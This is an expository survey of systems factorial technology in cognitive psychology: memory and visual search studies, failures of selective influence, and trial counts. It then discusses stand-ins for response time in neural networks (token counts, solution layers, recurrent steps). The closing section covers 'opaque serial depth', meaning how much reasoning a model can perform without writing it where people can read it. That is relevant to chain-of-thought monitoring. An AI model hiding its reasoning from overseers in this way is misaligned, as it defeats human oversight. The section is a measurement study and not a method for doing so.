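Townsend and Nozawa applied the design to a task in which people could respond as soon as they saw either of two dots of light. The results favoured a parallel race over serial processing. Few people would have expected the eye to check the dots one after the other in such a simple task. Memory search, where the argument about serial processing began, was a more demanding case.

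In a 2004 study, Townsend and Fifić applied the method to a version of Sternberg's task. Five people in Belgrade memorised two nonsense syllables, then saw a test syllable and had to identify it as old or new. Townsend and Fifić analysed only the trials with a new syllable, because a person must rule out both remembered syllables before answering.

Changing brightness can't slow a comparison with a remembered syllable, so the researchers varied how alike the syllables sounded. Someone who remembers MAL and NAM and then sees NAL must make two slow comparisons. For someone who remembers FAS and NAM and then sees LAM, the first comparison is fast and the second is slow. The test syllable appeared either 0.7 or 2 seconds after the memorised pair. Each person completed about 44 blocks of 128 trials, usually one block a day, which gave 300 to 400 trials for each condition at each delay. They made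 errors on less than 1 percent of the trials analysed.

Fifić (2014), in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, reanalysed these data and listed every person's MIC, in milliseconds:

| Participant | 0.7-second delay | 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | +7 |
| 2 | −5 | −21 |
| 3 | −37 | −43 |
| 4 | +15 | −27 |
| 5 | +10 | −36 |

Participant 3 had a clearly negative MIC at both delays, and the SIC curves were almost entirely below zero, as expected for a parallel system that waits for both comparisons to finish. Participant 1's MIC values were close to zero, and the SIC curves went from negative to positive, which is the serial exhaustive pattern. Townsend and Fifić concluded that the other three participants had searched serially after the short delay and in parallel after the long one.

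Some earlier researchers had suggested the opposite, that people can reach very recent items quickly and in parallel but have to search older ones one by one. Sternberg had also found evidence of serial search with a two-second delay, whereas four of these five people seemed to search in parallel at that delay. But he used lists of up to six digits, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Townsend and Fifić called their finding about the delay extremely tentative.

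The parallel results are firmer because no serial system in the theory can produce a significantly negative MIC. The serial diagnosis depends partly on *not* finding an interaction, which can also happen because the data are too noisy. A small difference in significance changed the diagnosis for Participant 2 at the long delay. In the 2004 analysis, the interaction was just significant at the 5 percent level, and the paper counted the result as parallel. In the 2014 reanalysis, the interaction just missed that level, and Fifić counted the result as serial. The shape of the SIC also gives some support to the serial diagnoses, but a parallel system that passes freed capacity to the remaining comparison would produce the same shape.

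Fifić, Van Til and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Short-term Memory Scanning Using The Systems Factorial Technology*, repeated the experiment in a modified form with 200 people and added trials with only one syllable to remember. They reported that the results supported those of the original study. But each person did only one session, so there was far less data for classifying each individual.

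### When the two items are on the screen

A 2008 visual search study by Fifić, Townsend and Eidels reversed the order of events. Participants saw the target for 0.4 seconds, then two items side by side, and decided whether either item was the target. Again the analysis used only trials without the target, and each item's similarity to the target made its comparison slow or fast. In the first experiment, the items were strings of one, two or three Cyrillic letters, and four people each did 30 blocks of 128 trials. In the second, another four people did 10 blocks with meaningless visual patterns.

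Participants had to reject both items, so an ordinary parallel system should have produced a negative MIC and a serial one an MIC of zero. With two-letter strings, all four participants instead had a large positive MIC, between 132 and 176 milliseconds. One of them took 1,106 milliseconds on average when both items resembled the target and 711 when only the left one did, so making the right item easier reduced the average by 395 milliseconds. When the left item was easy, the same change reduced it by only 221 milliseconds, from 802 to 581.

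With three letters, the MIC was positive for all four people and statistically significant for three. With single letters, three people had an MIC close to zero, and the fourth failed one of the method's basic checks. This person was slightly slower with one easy item on the left than with no easy item, which should not happen if the factors work as intended. In the experiment with patterns, two people had a significantly positive MIC and two did not.

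Fifić classifies the positive results as coactive, meaning that people pooled evidence from both items. A parallel race would also give a positive MIC, but people would then respond after rejecting just one item and would often miss a target in the other position. Pooling is plausible if people saw the two strings as a single pattern.

Indiana University's *short term processing*, a summary of projects from Townsend's laboratory, reports that both serial and parallel models could fit visual search data of this kind with particular added assumptions, such as an interaction between the two items. When the experimenters showed the two items one after the other, which forces people to process them serially, the effects became additive, as the theory predicts. The effects could also become additive when the two items on the screen looked less alike, which suggests that similar items had been affecting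 each other's processing.

### Why the analysis goes person by person

Fifić combined the memory and visual search data, counting each person once for every delay or string length, which gave 26 results. Individually, 12 looked serial, 9 coactive, 4 parallel and one unclear. He then calculated what a researcher would have concluded from group averages.

In the memory study, the averaged MIC was −15 milliseconds and statistically significant, so all ten results would have counted as parallel, although six looked serial individually. Townsend and Fifić had said in 2004 that averaging would make everyone look serial. Either way, the average would have hidden the differences between people. Averaging can also point to a process that nobody uses. If half of a group search in parallel, which gives a negative MIC, and the other half pool the evidence, which gives a positive one, the two can cancel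 out and leave an MIC of zero, the mark of serial processing.

Fifić also tried a shortcut from many earlier studies, which merges the LH and HL conditions and plots response time against the number of items dissimilar to the target (zero, one or two). Researchers had taken a straight line through these three points as evidence of serial search. In Fifić's data, a straight line accounted for at least 92 percent of the variation in all 26 cases, including those that the full design classed as parallel or coactive. When he averaged across everyone, the fit was almost perfect, and response time fell by 100 milliseconds with each dissimilar item. A researcher with only that line would have concluded that everyone searched serially.

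## When does systems factorial technology mislead?

The factorial design depends most on selective influence. In the task with two dots of light, for example, dimming the left dot must slow detection of that dot without affecting detection of the right one.

Suppose a serial system detects both dots, one after the other, and needs 100 milliseconds for a dim dot and 60 for a bright one. Selective influence could fail in at least two ways. Two dim dots might make the whole display so faint that detecting the right one takes 130 milliseconds. Or the glare from a bright left dot might make a dim right dot harder to see, so that this combination takes the extra 30 milliseconds. The average detection times, and the mean interaction contrast (MIC) calculated from them, would be:

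| Condition (left dot first) | Selective influence holds | Two dim dots interfere | Bright left dot causes glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, dim | 200 | 230 | 200 |
| Dim, bright | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Bright, dim | 160 | 160 | 190 |
| Bright, bright | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| MIC | 0 | +30 | −30 |

The system is serial in every column, but a researcher would infer a coactive system or a parallel race from an MIC of +30, and a parallel system that waits for both detections from an MIC of −30. Townsend and Thomas (1994), in *Stochastic dependencies in parallel and serial models*, showed that almost any pattern of interactions between the average times can appear when selective influence fails. Selective influence can also fail indirectly. If a slow first detection leaves the person less time to prepare for the second, the left dot's brightness affects both detections, even though it doesn't directly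 affect how visible the right dot is.

Some kinds of dependence between the two processing times are harmless. A tired person may detect both dots slowly, so the two times rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to brightness. *Noncontextuality with Marginal Selectivity in Reconstructing Mental Architectures* (2015) treats each processing time as a function of its own factor and a random source that both processes share. For any given value of that source, each process takes a fixed time at each brightness. If dimming a dot never speeds up its detection, the survivor interaction contrast (SIC) of a race is 0 or 1 at every moment for each value of the source, so averaging over those values can't make it negative. Similarly, the SIC of a parallel system that waits for both processes can't become positive.

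### Why the usual check is weak

Researchers usually cannot observe how long each process takes, so they check the order of the survivor functions of the total response time. At every moment, a person should be most likely to still be working when both dots are dim and least likely when both are bright, with the mixed conditions in between. Psychologists call this ordering stochastic dominance. If the order is wrong, at least one assumption has failed.

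However, the correct order is weak evidence that the assumptions hold. Both faulty columns in the table are in the correct order, because the times fall whenever either dot becomes brighter. If the rest of the response time varies in the same way in all four conditions, the full survivor functions are in the correct order too.

The check also requires factors that clearly speed up or slow down each process, tested in every combination. *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Standard Two-Process Serial Models* (2017) points out that not every experiment allows this.

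### A more direct test

*Testing Selective Influence Directly Using Trackball Movement Tasks* (Zhang, Yang and Kujala, 2018) uses a task that produces a separate record of each process. Participants saw a fixed dot in one circle and rolled a trackball to move a second dot to the matching place in another circle. One process adjusts the horizontal position and the other adjusts the vertical position. Thirteen students each completed 1,680 or 1,860 trials without time pressure.

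The researchers knew much of the right answer in advance. Both coordinates had to match, so nobody should have stopped after adjusting only one. The computer also recorded the dot's position every 10 milliseconds, and in a typical trial the dot moved diagonally, which rules out adjusting one coordinate after the other. The SIC and MIC should therefore have indicated either a parallel system in which both processes must finish or a coactive one.

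To test selective influence, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the horizontal position where people left the dot depended only on the target's horizontal position, and the vertical position only on the target's vertical position. Only five of the thirteen participants passed. One who failed was given targets 20 to 50 pixels to the right of centre, and left the dot an average of 42 pixels to the right when the target was low and 38 when it was high.

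Passing this comparison is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose people end up left or right of one cutoff and above or below another, each half the time in all four conditions. In three conditions, "right" always goes with "up" and "left" with "down", but in the fourth the pairing is reversed. Neither coordinate, taken alone, is affected by the other's target. But if each result depended only on its own target and a shared random source, the pairings in the first three conditions would force the same pairing in the fourth. The linear feasibility test detects such contradictions by checking whether a single set of joint probabilities can reproduce all four conditions. All five remaining participants passed it.

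All thirteen participants passed the ordering check, including the eight who had failed the test of selective influence. For one of those eight, the MIC was +563 milliseconds and the SIC was significantly positive but not significantly negative. This pattern indicates a race, in which the person presses the button after matching just one coordinate. The task ruled out that strategy, so the ordering check did not prevent a wrong diagnosis.

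The ordering check was also easy to pass. Five people passed it even though their survivor functions did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The researchers also chose which target distances to label slow after looking at each person's data. The check worked better in a second task, where eleven people adjusted the shape of a flower. Five of them failed the test of selective influence, and most of those five also had survivor functions in the wrong order.

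The new test has its own weakness. It uses the dot's final position, but the theory concerns how long each adjustment took. Zhang and colleagues say they are speculating that selective influence on position implies selective influence on time. Someone could place the dot accurately in both directions even if a difficult vertical adjustment had slowed the horizontal one. The researchers could measure capacity for four of the five people who passed, and three of those four had supercapacity. The two adjustments may have helped each other, or the time spent on a final check and a click, which people need only once per trial, may have inflated the measure.

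### When processes help or hinder each other

Parallel processes can affect each other while they run, and this can make one architecture look like another. Take a parallel system that waits for both processes, with exponential processing times that average 120 milliseconds for a slow process and 60 for a fast one. When one process finishes, the speed of the other may change. The average response times in milliseconds are then:

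| Speed of the remaining process | Both slow | One slow | Both fast | MIC | The pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 300 | 240 | 150 | −30 | Parallel, waits for both |
| Unchanged | 180 | 140 | 90 | −10 | Parallel, waits for both |
| Doubled | 120 | 90 | 60 | 0 | Serial, exhaustive |
| Quadrupled | 90 | 65 | 45 | +5 | Coactive |

The SIC is equally misleading. When the speed doubles, the curve's negative and positive areas are equal, as in a serial exhaustive system. When the speed quadruples, the curve has a negative area followed by a larger positive one, as in a coactive system. Hindrance does not mislead in this example, because it only makes the already negative MIC more negative.

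A race can turn into a coactive system by degrees. Suppose that each process counts pieces of evidence for its own dot, and the first to reach a threshold triggers the response. If some of the evidence for each dot also counts towards the other, the processes speed each other up. If all of it does, both counts equal the total, and the system pools its evidence. A small dip in the SIC may therefore come from a race in which the processes share some of their evidence.

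Eidels, Houpt and colleagues, in *Nice Guys Finish Fast and Bad Guys Finish Last*, studied several models with such interactions. They recommend combining the SIC with the capacity coefficient, which compares performance on two items with performance on each alone, and conclude that the two measures together identify the underlying system precisely. *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding*, a study of how people perceive groups of faces, explains why this can work. Parallel processes that help each other often produce supercapacity, and those that hinder each other often produce limited capacity. Serial exhaustive systems should also have limited capacity. Supercapacity in the "doubled" row would therefore show that the system is not an ordinary serial one.

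But the coefficient doesn't resolve every case. A researcher would also expect a coactive system to show the supercapacity in the "quadrupled" row. The fixed-rate parallel system that reproduced Sternberg's straight line matches a serial exhaustive system in the single-dot trials as well, so no analysis of response times from a task that requires both detections can separate the two. A task that ends with the first detection could separate them, but people may process the dots differently when the instructions change.

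*Parametric supplements to systems factorial analysis* (Cox and Criss, 2019) proposes identifying parallel processes that interact by adding accumulator models, in which evidence for each process builds up to a threshold. But the researcher must then assume how evidence accumulates, an assumption the SIC was designed to avoid.

### More than two processes

Yang, Fifić and Townsend extended the SIC to any number of processes in 2014. With three, the researcher calculates the ordinary two-process curve once with the third process slow and once with it fast, and subtracts the second from the first. If a, b and c are the probabilities that the slow processes are still running at time t, and a′, b′ and c′ are those for the fast ones, a parallel race gives:

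SIC(t) = (a − a′)(b − b′)(c − c′)

A parallel system that waits for all three processes to finish gives the same expression as one that stops when the first finishes. With two processes, changing the stopping rule reverses the sign of the curve, but with three, the extra subtraction reverses it again. The two stopping rules therefore produce identical curves if the processing times are the same. To tell the rules apart, the researcher can keep the third process at one speed and use the ordinary two-process contrast.

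A third process gives the serial exhaustive curve an extra bend. With typical processing times, the curve is positive, then negative, then positive again. Detecting these sign changes takes more data, and the contrast is also noisier because it combines eight conditions instead of four. To measure a contrast of the same size with the same precision, each added process requires twice as many conditions and twice as many trials per condition, which quadruples the total number of trials.

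### Errors and guesses

The original theory covers only tasks in which people make almost no errors. Suppose a person uses serial exhaustive processing, with an MIC of zero, and averages 700 milliseconds when both items are hard. In that condition only, the person now guesses after 300 milliseconds on a fifth of the trials, and half the guesses are right. Discarding the errors removes only the wrong guesses, so one in nine of the remaining responses is still a guess. The average for the hard condition falls to about 656 milliseconds and the MIC to −44, which would suggest parallel processing.

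Gondan (2024) reports in *Interaction contrasts for choice responses* that slightly extending the ordering assumption makes the original theorems apply to tasks with many errors. Gondan also derives separate predictions for correct and wrong responses. This kind of analysis keeps wrong answers as evidence by tracking both the probability that the person has responded correctly by each moment and the probability that they have responded wrongly.

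### How many trials?

Researchers judged survivor interaction contrast (SIC) curves by eye for years, until *The Statistical Properties of the Survivor Interaction Contrast* (Houpt and Townsend, 2010) introduced a statistical test that can reject certain classes of models. The test's null hypothesis is that the curve is zero throughout, which is also the curve expected from a serial system that stops after one process. Too few trials, or a factor that barely changes processing speed, can therefore produce the same test result as such a system.

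To reduce this bias, Zhang and colleagues used a 33 percent significance level instead of the usual 5 percent. At that level, a test would wrongly judge a truly flat curve not to be flat up to a third of the time. At the 5 percent level, only two of the thirteen people in the dot task would have been clearly diagnosed, one with parallel processing that waits for both coordinates and the other with the race that the task had ruled out.

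Separating a serial exhaustive system from a coactive one requires especially many trials, because the diagnosis depends on whether the MIC is above zero. If response times within each condition have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, 400 trials per condition give an MIC with a standard error of 20 milliseconds. Detecting a true MIC of 20 milliseconds with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level takes about 3,100 trials per condition, or 12,500 in total. The MICs of over 130 milliseconds in the visual search study with two-letter strings were much easier to detect.

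Houpt and Fifić (2017), in *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to distinguishing serial and parallel processing*, estimate each person's MIC together with the spread across the group, so that a noisy individual estimate draws on everyone's data. This gets more from limited data, especially when the people are similar. If some search serially and others in parallel, the model has to allow for distinct groups, or it may pull their estimates towards a middle value that fits neither group.

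### What a clean curve rules out

The following conclusions assume that the factors are selective, the person makes few errors and works the same way on every trial, and there are enough trials. An SIC that is negative throughout, with a clearly negative MIC, rules out serial processing, a race and coactive processing (pooled evidence). The parallel processes may still hinder each other, or help each other a little. A curve that is never negative also rules out serial processing, but a coactive system remains possible if its early dip was too small to detect.

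A curve with equal negative and positive areas is less decisive, because the fixed-rate parallel system also produces it. A flat curve supports a serial system that stops after one process, but only if the factors clearly changed the response times and the experiment had enough trials to reveal an interaction.

Even the clearest curve can show only how the two processes are arranged, not what they do. The researcher assumes that brightness affects detection, but the same curve could arise if brightness affected two later steps, such as deciding whether each faint signal was really a dot.

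## What can stand in for response time in a neural network?

Response-time tests need a time for every trial, but a forward pass has no useful one. A transformer with 40 layers runs all 40 whether the question is 2 + 2 or the capital of Illinois, and wall-clock time depends mostly on hardware and server load. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, such as the number of tokens a model writes before it answers or the layer at which its answer settles.

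A good substitute for response time has to vary from item to item and be larger whenever the network needs more processing. It also has to yield a usable distribution, because the survivor interaction contrast (SIC) compares the full distributions of response times in four conditions.

Much of the SIC analysis only requires a measure that always ranks a longer process above a shorter one, even if it stretches some parts of the time scale and squeezes others. This distortion moves the points of the SIC curve left or right without changing their height, so a curve that is never negative, never positive or zero throughout stays that way. But the areas under the curve change, and so does the mean interaction contrast (MIC). For example, a serial exhaustive system that always takes 240, 180, 180 and 120 milliseconds in the four conditions has an MIC of zero. If a researcher first takes the natural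 logarithm of each time, as is common with token counts, the MIC becomes −0.12, which would suggest parallel processing.

### Counting reasoning tokens

The length of a model's chain of thought varies from problem to problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a 2025 study by de Varda and others in which the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 produced predicted how long people took on the same problems. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a task, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times between problems of one kind. Across tasks the correlation was 0.97, but it was calculated from only seven averages.

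Hu and Wang tested two open models from OpenAI on six of these tasks and found correlations between token counts and human response times ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. The models also produced more tokens for harder sums than for easier ones, such as adding three numbers instead of two, in 47 of 48 comparisons, so token counts rank arithmetic problems by difficulty fairly well.

However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between token counts and human response times on 50 items based on made-up words. Question length alone can also create a match, since people take longer to read longer questions. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length and human response time correlated at 0.669, and the researchers had to remove the effect of length before comparing people with models.

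A factorial test needs the count to track the model's own processing, which is not quite the same as matching human times. Models can write at length for other reasons. Hu and Wang cite a study in which developers trained models to imitate other models' written reasoning. The imitators still wrote long chains of thought, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, against 0.64 for the originals. One critic points out that models also write lengthy reasoning for 2 + 2.

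Like response times, token counts have many low values and a few very high ones. But a model that always picks its most likely next token, as in Hu and Wang's experiment, writes the same number of tokens every time for a given prompt. To get a distribution, a researcher can sample tokens according to their probabilities or use many different items in each condition. The two distributions could have different shapes, because the first reflects random sampling and the second reflects differences between items.

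### Visual search in vision-language models

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, measured effort by the number of tokens a model produced in classic search tasks. The models took images as well as text, and answered yes or no to whether a display contained the target. In the feature search, the target was a red T among black Ts. In the conjunction search, it was a red T among red Ls and black Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified it. The displays held 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters, and half contained the target. Each combination of search, size and target presence had 25 displays. The human data came from an earlier study with 75,910 trials.

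In the feature search, token counts stayed nearly flat, with no slope above half a token per item. In the conjunction search, they rose with the number of items for the models that wrote out a lot of reasoning. GPT-5.5, one of the two most capable models tested, showed the clearest rise, at 4.98 tokens per item when the target was present. Wick also blurred the images to test whether small letters were hard to read. GPT-5.5 used at least as many tokens on sharp letters as on mildly blurred ones, so legibility was probably not the main reason for the slope.

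| Search | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, conjunction (milliseconds per item) | 9.2 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.5, conjunction (tokens per item) | 4.98 | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, conjunction (tokens per item) | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5, black T among black Ls (tokens per item) | 3.8 | 12.5 |

For people, the slope was 2.8 times as steep when the target was absent, which makes sense if they stop once they find the target and otherwise keep checking. GPT-5.5's slope was steeper when the target was present. Wick suggests that the model may write extra tokens to confirm and locate the target, and finish early when it answers no. Wick treats this reversal as a general difference between models and people, but it disappeared in the search for a black T among black Ls, where GPT-5.5's slope was steeper when the target was absent, as it was for people.

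Claude Opus 4.8, which adjusts the length of its own reasoning, used a median of only about five tokens per trial in the colour experiment. With black Ts and Ls, it used three or four at every display size and still made no mistakes. In people, flat response times with perfect accuracy would be strong evidence of parallel processing, but the model's flat token counts show only that it did the search without writing about it. The search took place inside forward passes, and we can't tell from a token count whether the model examined the letters in successive layers or all at once.

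In another task, the models had to say whether a display of vertical bars contained a tilted one. Claude was right on only 51 of the 100 displays without a tilted bar. GPT-5.5 was right on all 100 but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when the bars were tilted and it had to look for a vertical one. The same difficulty showed up as errors in one model and as extra tokens in the other, so a researcher who counts tokens also has to check accuracy.

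Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, used accuracy alone as a stand-in for response time. They showed 1,250 people and three small Google models the same images, each with 4 to 256 shapes, and asked whether one was a solid yellow square or cube. The models answered without written reasoning, so they compared the models' error rates with people's response times. The rank correlation across 18 kinds of display was 0.91.

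The models' errors nevertheless differed from people's. People took longer over most displays without a target and made fewer errors on them. The models often favoured one answer. In the hardest three-dimensional displays, they missed up to 79 percent of the targets but almost never reported one that was not there. In a simpler conjunction search, they reported a target that was not there on more than half of the largest displays. An error rate therefore reflects both the difficulty of a search and a bias towards answering yes or no. It is also a single number for each condition, so the SIC cannot be calculated from it.

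Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, made the comparison fairer by limiting how long people could view each display, so that harder searches led people to make more errors instead of taking more time. Their models had to locate a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed flat up to 99 distractors when the target had its own colour, but fell as distractors were added when only shape set the target apart. Accuracy can therefore separate easy searches from hard ones, but a drop doesn't show that the search is serial, because a parallel system can also make more errors when it has more items to handle.

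### The old problem with rising slopes

A token count that rises with the number of items does not prove serial search, although Wick calls a straight-line rise the canonical sign of a serial operation. The mimicry proofs apply to token counts as well as to response times, so the rise is no more conclusive than Sternberg's slope was.

Suppose a model examines every letter in every forward pass, but gains less evidence about each one when there are more of them. With n letters, each pass adds 2/n units of evidence about each letter, and the model answers once it has 10 units about each. It then needs 5n tokens, which is 20 for four letters and 160 for thirty-two. This slope of 5 tokens per letter is almost exactly GPT-5.5's slope in the conjunction search. A model that examined the letters one at a time, and used five tokens to describe each, would produce the same line.

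Reading the chain of thought might help to tell parallel search from serial reasoning, and Wick says that understanding the reversed slopes would require the reasoning from individual trials. A list of letters in the text would show that the model wrote about them in order, but the model could have examined the letters before writing about them. Wick also can't rule out that models simply write more about busier images.

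### Finding the layer where the answer settles

Another substitute for response time is the solution layer, the earliest layer from which the answer read out of the network no longer changes.

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, measured a stand-in for response time in VGGT, a transformer trained to estimate depth and camera positions from several pictures of a scene. Each trial had three images, two of the same object from different angles and one of another object, and the task was to pick the odd one out. At each of 24 layers, the researchers compared the activations for the three images and took the least similar image as the answer. Their measure was the earliest layer at which this answer was correct and after which it stayed correct.

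People took longer on trials with a later solution layer, by about 31 milliseconds per layer, with a correlation of 0.796. That correlation is across the averages of apparently 19 groups of trials, and averaging hides most of the variation between single trials. After controlling for the model's confidence, the correlation was only 0.159, so the solution layer accounted for about 2.5 percent of the variation that confidence left unexplained. The 0.159 figure must describe single trials, because its reported significance level would require more than a thousand data points. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the match may reflect shared difficulty instead of a shared method. People also move their eyes between the images, and nothing in a single forward pass corresponds to that.

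Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, took similar measurements in 18 language models and two vision models. In the language tasks, they used the logit lens to compare the correct answer at each layer ℓ with a particular wrong one:

Δ(ℓ) = log p(correct at ℓ) − log p(wrong at ℓ)

The "time to decision" is the layer from which Δ stays at zero or above. A separate "change of mind" score measures how strongly the network favoured the wrong answer along the way. In one task, the models had to name capitals that are not the largest city, such as Springfield in Illinois, where Chicago is an easy mistake. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one later. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B favoured the right one throughout.

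Decisions generally came later when there was a tempting wrong answer. In many cases, the layer-by-layer measures also improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times over those from the final layer alone.

Time to decision only measures when OLMo finishes evaluating a city, so an earlier decision for Chicago than for Springfield doesn't show that OLMo considered Chicago first. It could have started evaluating both cities at the same layer, with evidence building up faster for the more familiar one.

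The solution layer also doesn't always vary with difficulty. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models on family stories with two to ten links. In one two-link story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model had to complete the sentence "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In several of the largest models, correct answers began to appear a few layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most smaller models, they began to appear at the same layer whatever the length.

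A correct answer can appear at an intermediate layer and be gone by the last. On ten-link stories, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 percent accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10 percent at the last layer, where its top choice was often a blank line to fill in. The researchers think this is partly because the prompt was not in the format the model was trained on. If the solution layer is defined as the layer from which the answer lasts until the end, most of these stories would have none, even though the network had solved many of them at earlier layers.

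Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to trace when information about one relationship reached the position where the model answers. The models generally started gathering this information in earlier layers when the stories were longer. Extra work can therefore make processing start earlier as well as end later, but a solution layer measures only where it ends.

The solution layer also depends on the criterion. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model in which the right token enters the top 20 at layer 6 but ranks first only at the last layer. A standard transformer given the same input computes the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the solution layer of one item is a fixed whole number, at most 24 in VGGT. Getting a distribution therefore requires many items.

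Researchers can also combine depth with token counts. For each token a model writes, *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the layer at which the model's prediction settles close to its final form. The "deep-thinking ratio" is the share of tokens that settle only in the deepest layers. With a cutoff at 80 percent of the model's depth, a token in a 40-layer model counts if it settles at layer 32 or later. The ratio can distinguish a long but easy chain of thought from one that needs more computation per token.

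### Early exits and recurrent steps

An early exit ends the computation at an intermediate layer once the prediction there is confident enough. Engineers use this method to save computing power. With a confidence threshold of 90 percent, a network might answer one question at layer 12 and another at layer 30. The exit layer is closer to a real response time than a solution layer, which a researcher works out afterwards from a complete run. Raising the threshold makes the network slower and usually more accurate, a trade-off that people also make. Early exits can also produce fast errors. If OLMo's confidence in "Chicago" had passed the threshold in a middle layer, the model would have stopped there and given that wrong answer.

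Recurrent networks, including some language models, run the same layers repeatedly and feed the activations back in each time, so the number of steps can serve as time. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to output its uncertainty at every step. Their measure is the area under the uncertainty curve, which is larger when the network stays uncertain for longer. In one task, the network had to decide whether two dots lay on the same object. The measure increased with the distance between the dots, as human response times do.

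The researchers describe this as a serial spread of attention, but in their recordings, activity starts at each of the two dots and gradually fills the object. The measure rose with distance even though activity apparently spread outwards from both dots at once.

In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained recurrent networks to recognise objects in small photographs in up to five steps, with a penalty for relying on later steps. The network makes a prediction at every step and gives each prediction a weight. The time used is the weighted average of the step numbers. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.75 steps.

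The networks used more time when part of the image was covered, although they had never seen covered images in training. Time used also correlated with human response times at 0.299, and at 0.258 after controlling for image difficulty. The correlation is modest, but the networks were not trained on any human data. All five steps run for every image, so the measure reflects how much the answer relies on later steps, not when the network could have stopped.

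Recurrent networks like this one may be better at producing distributions of response times. Butkus and colleagues add random noise to the activations at each step. If the noise stays on after training, repeated runs on the same image can take different amounts of time, much as a person's repeated trials do.

### Using the whole distribution

Even a measure with a good distribution is of limited use if researchers look only at its average. In *Distributional signatures of computation*, van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) had people look for a 7-by-7-pixel emoticon in a field of between 400 and nearly 320,000 random black and white pixels. One person completed 1,398 trials, and 93 others averaged 171 each.

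The researchers compared these people with three computer models. Two sample one location at a time and add up noisy evidence on a map of the whole field. One of these chooses each location at random, and the other chooses the location most likely to hold the target. The third model is a small neural network that moves a window of 90 by 90 pixels to random places. It checks many positions in the window at once and checks again if it detects a match, but it keeps no record of where the window has been.

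Average search time rose in a roughly straight line for all three models and for the person with the most trials. The researchers could not tell from the slopes which model was closest to the human, because a model's steps have no fixed length in seconds. They then divided each search time by the number of pixels and compared the shapes of the distributions. The human times were mostly short, with a long tail of slow searches. The window model came closest to this shape, and the random sampler was furthest. Two statistical comparisons using the other 93 people gave the same ranking.

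Two search methods can produce differently shaped distributions even when their averages both grow linearly with the number of places to search. Suppose a target is in one of ten places. A searcher who checks the places in order is equally likely to finish on any look from the first to the tenth, and needs 5.5 looks on average. A searcher who picks a place at random each time, with no memory of earlier looks, needs 10 on average and is still searching after 20 looks on 12 percent of trials. With n places, the averages are (n + 1)/2 and n, but the first distribution is flat and ends at n looks, while the second has a long tail.

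All three models search one place or window at a time, so the comparison distinguished ways of searching serially but did not test serial against parallel search. The shape of the distribution cannot settle that question alone, because a parallel system that divides a fixed capacity among all n places could find the target after an exponentially distributed time with a mean of n looks, which is almost the same distribution as a searcher with no memory would produce. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues warn that different mechanisms may produce similar shapes and that one system may mix several mechanisms. They propose using the method on large AI systems, but that would take much more data than the 25 displays per condition in Wick's experiments.

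## How much serial reasoning can happen between written tokens?

A model that writes only a few tokens before it answers can still do a lot of computation in its forward passes, but its architecture limits how much of that computation can consist of steps that depend on one another.

Suppose a question takes three steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A transformer layer can use only what lower layers have computed, at its own position or at earlier ones, so each step must happen in higher layers than the last. After the last layer, a standard model can continue only by writing a token, which becomes input to the first layer in the next pass. Some experimental models feed a hidden state back in instead. Steps that don't need one another's results can share the same layers, so ten independent lookups take no more depth than one lookup if the network has enough heads, neurons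 and positions.

A network that evaluates plans in parallel can evaluate more of them without using more layers, but longer plans need more layers because each step depends on the one before.

Some tasks need fewer dependent steps than they seem to. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions in a row, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one is left, takes three rounds. The forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* describes another shortcut. If the second step depends on how the first turns out, a network can compute the second step for every possible outcome at once and discard the results it doesn't need. This requires less depth but more width, and the number of combinations multiplies with every further step.

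*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on any transformer, however it was trained. If researchers replace its chain of thought with filler that doesn't depend on the content, such as a row of dots, its accuracy cannot exceed that of the best circuit of some fixed depth. One test task resembles following five cups through a series of shuffles, with 60 possible final arrangements. For long series, the theory predicts that a model without written reasoning can only guess. Small transformers that had learned to write down the arrangement after each shuffle solved series of 8 to 128 shuffles, but fell to chance when the researchers erased that text. Models without a chain of thought solved only short series, though deeper models could handle longer ones.

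The theorem concerns what happens as problems grow. It doesn't give the number of steps at which a particular model has to start writing.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to put a number on a model's capacity for unwritten serial work. They treat the computation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and mark the points that people can read, which are usually the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit between readable points. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. (The size limit rules out a giant table that simply lists the answer to every input.)

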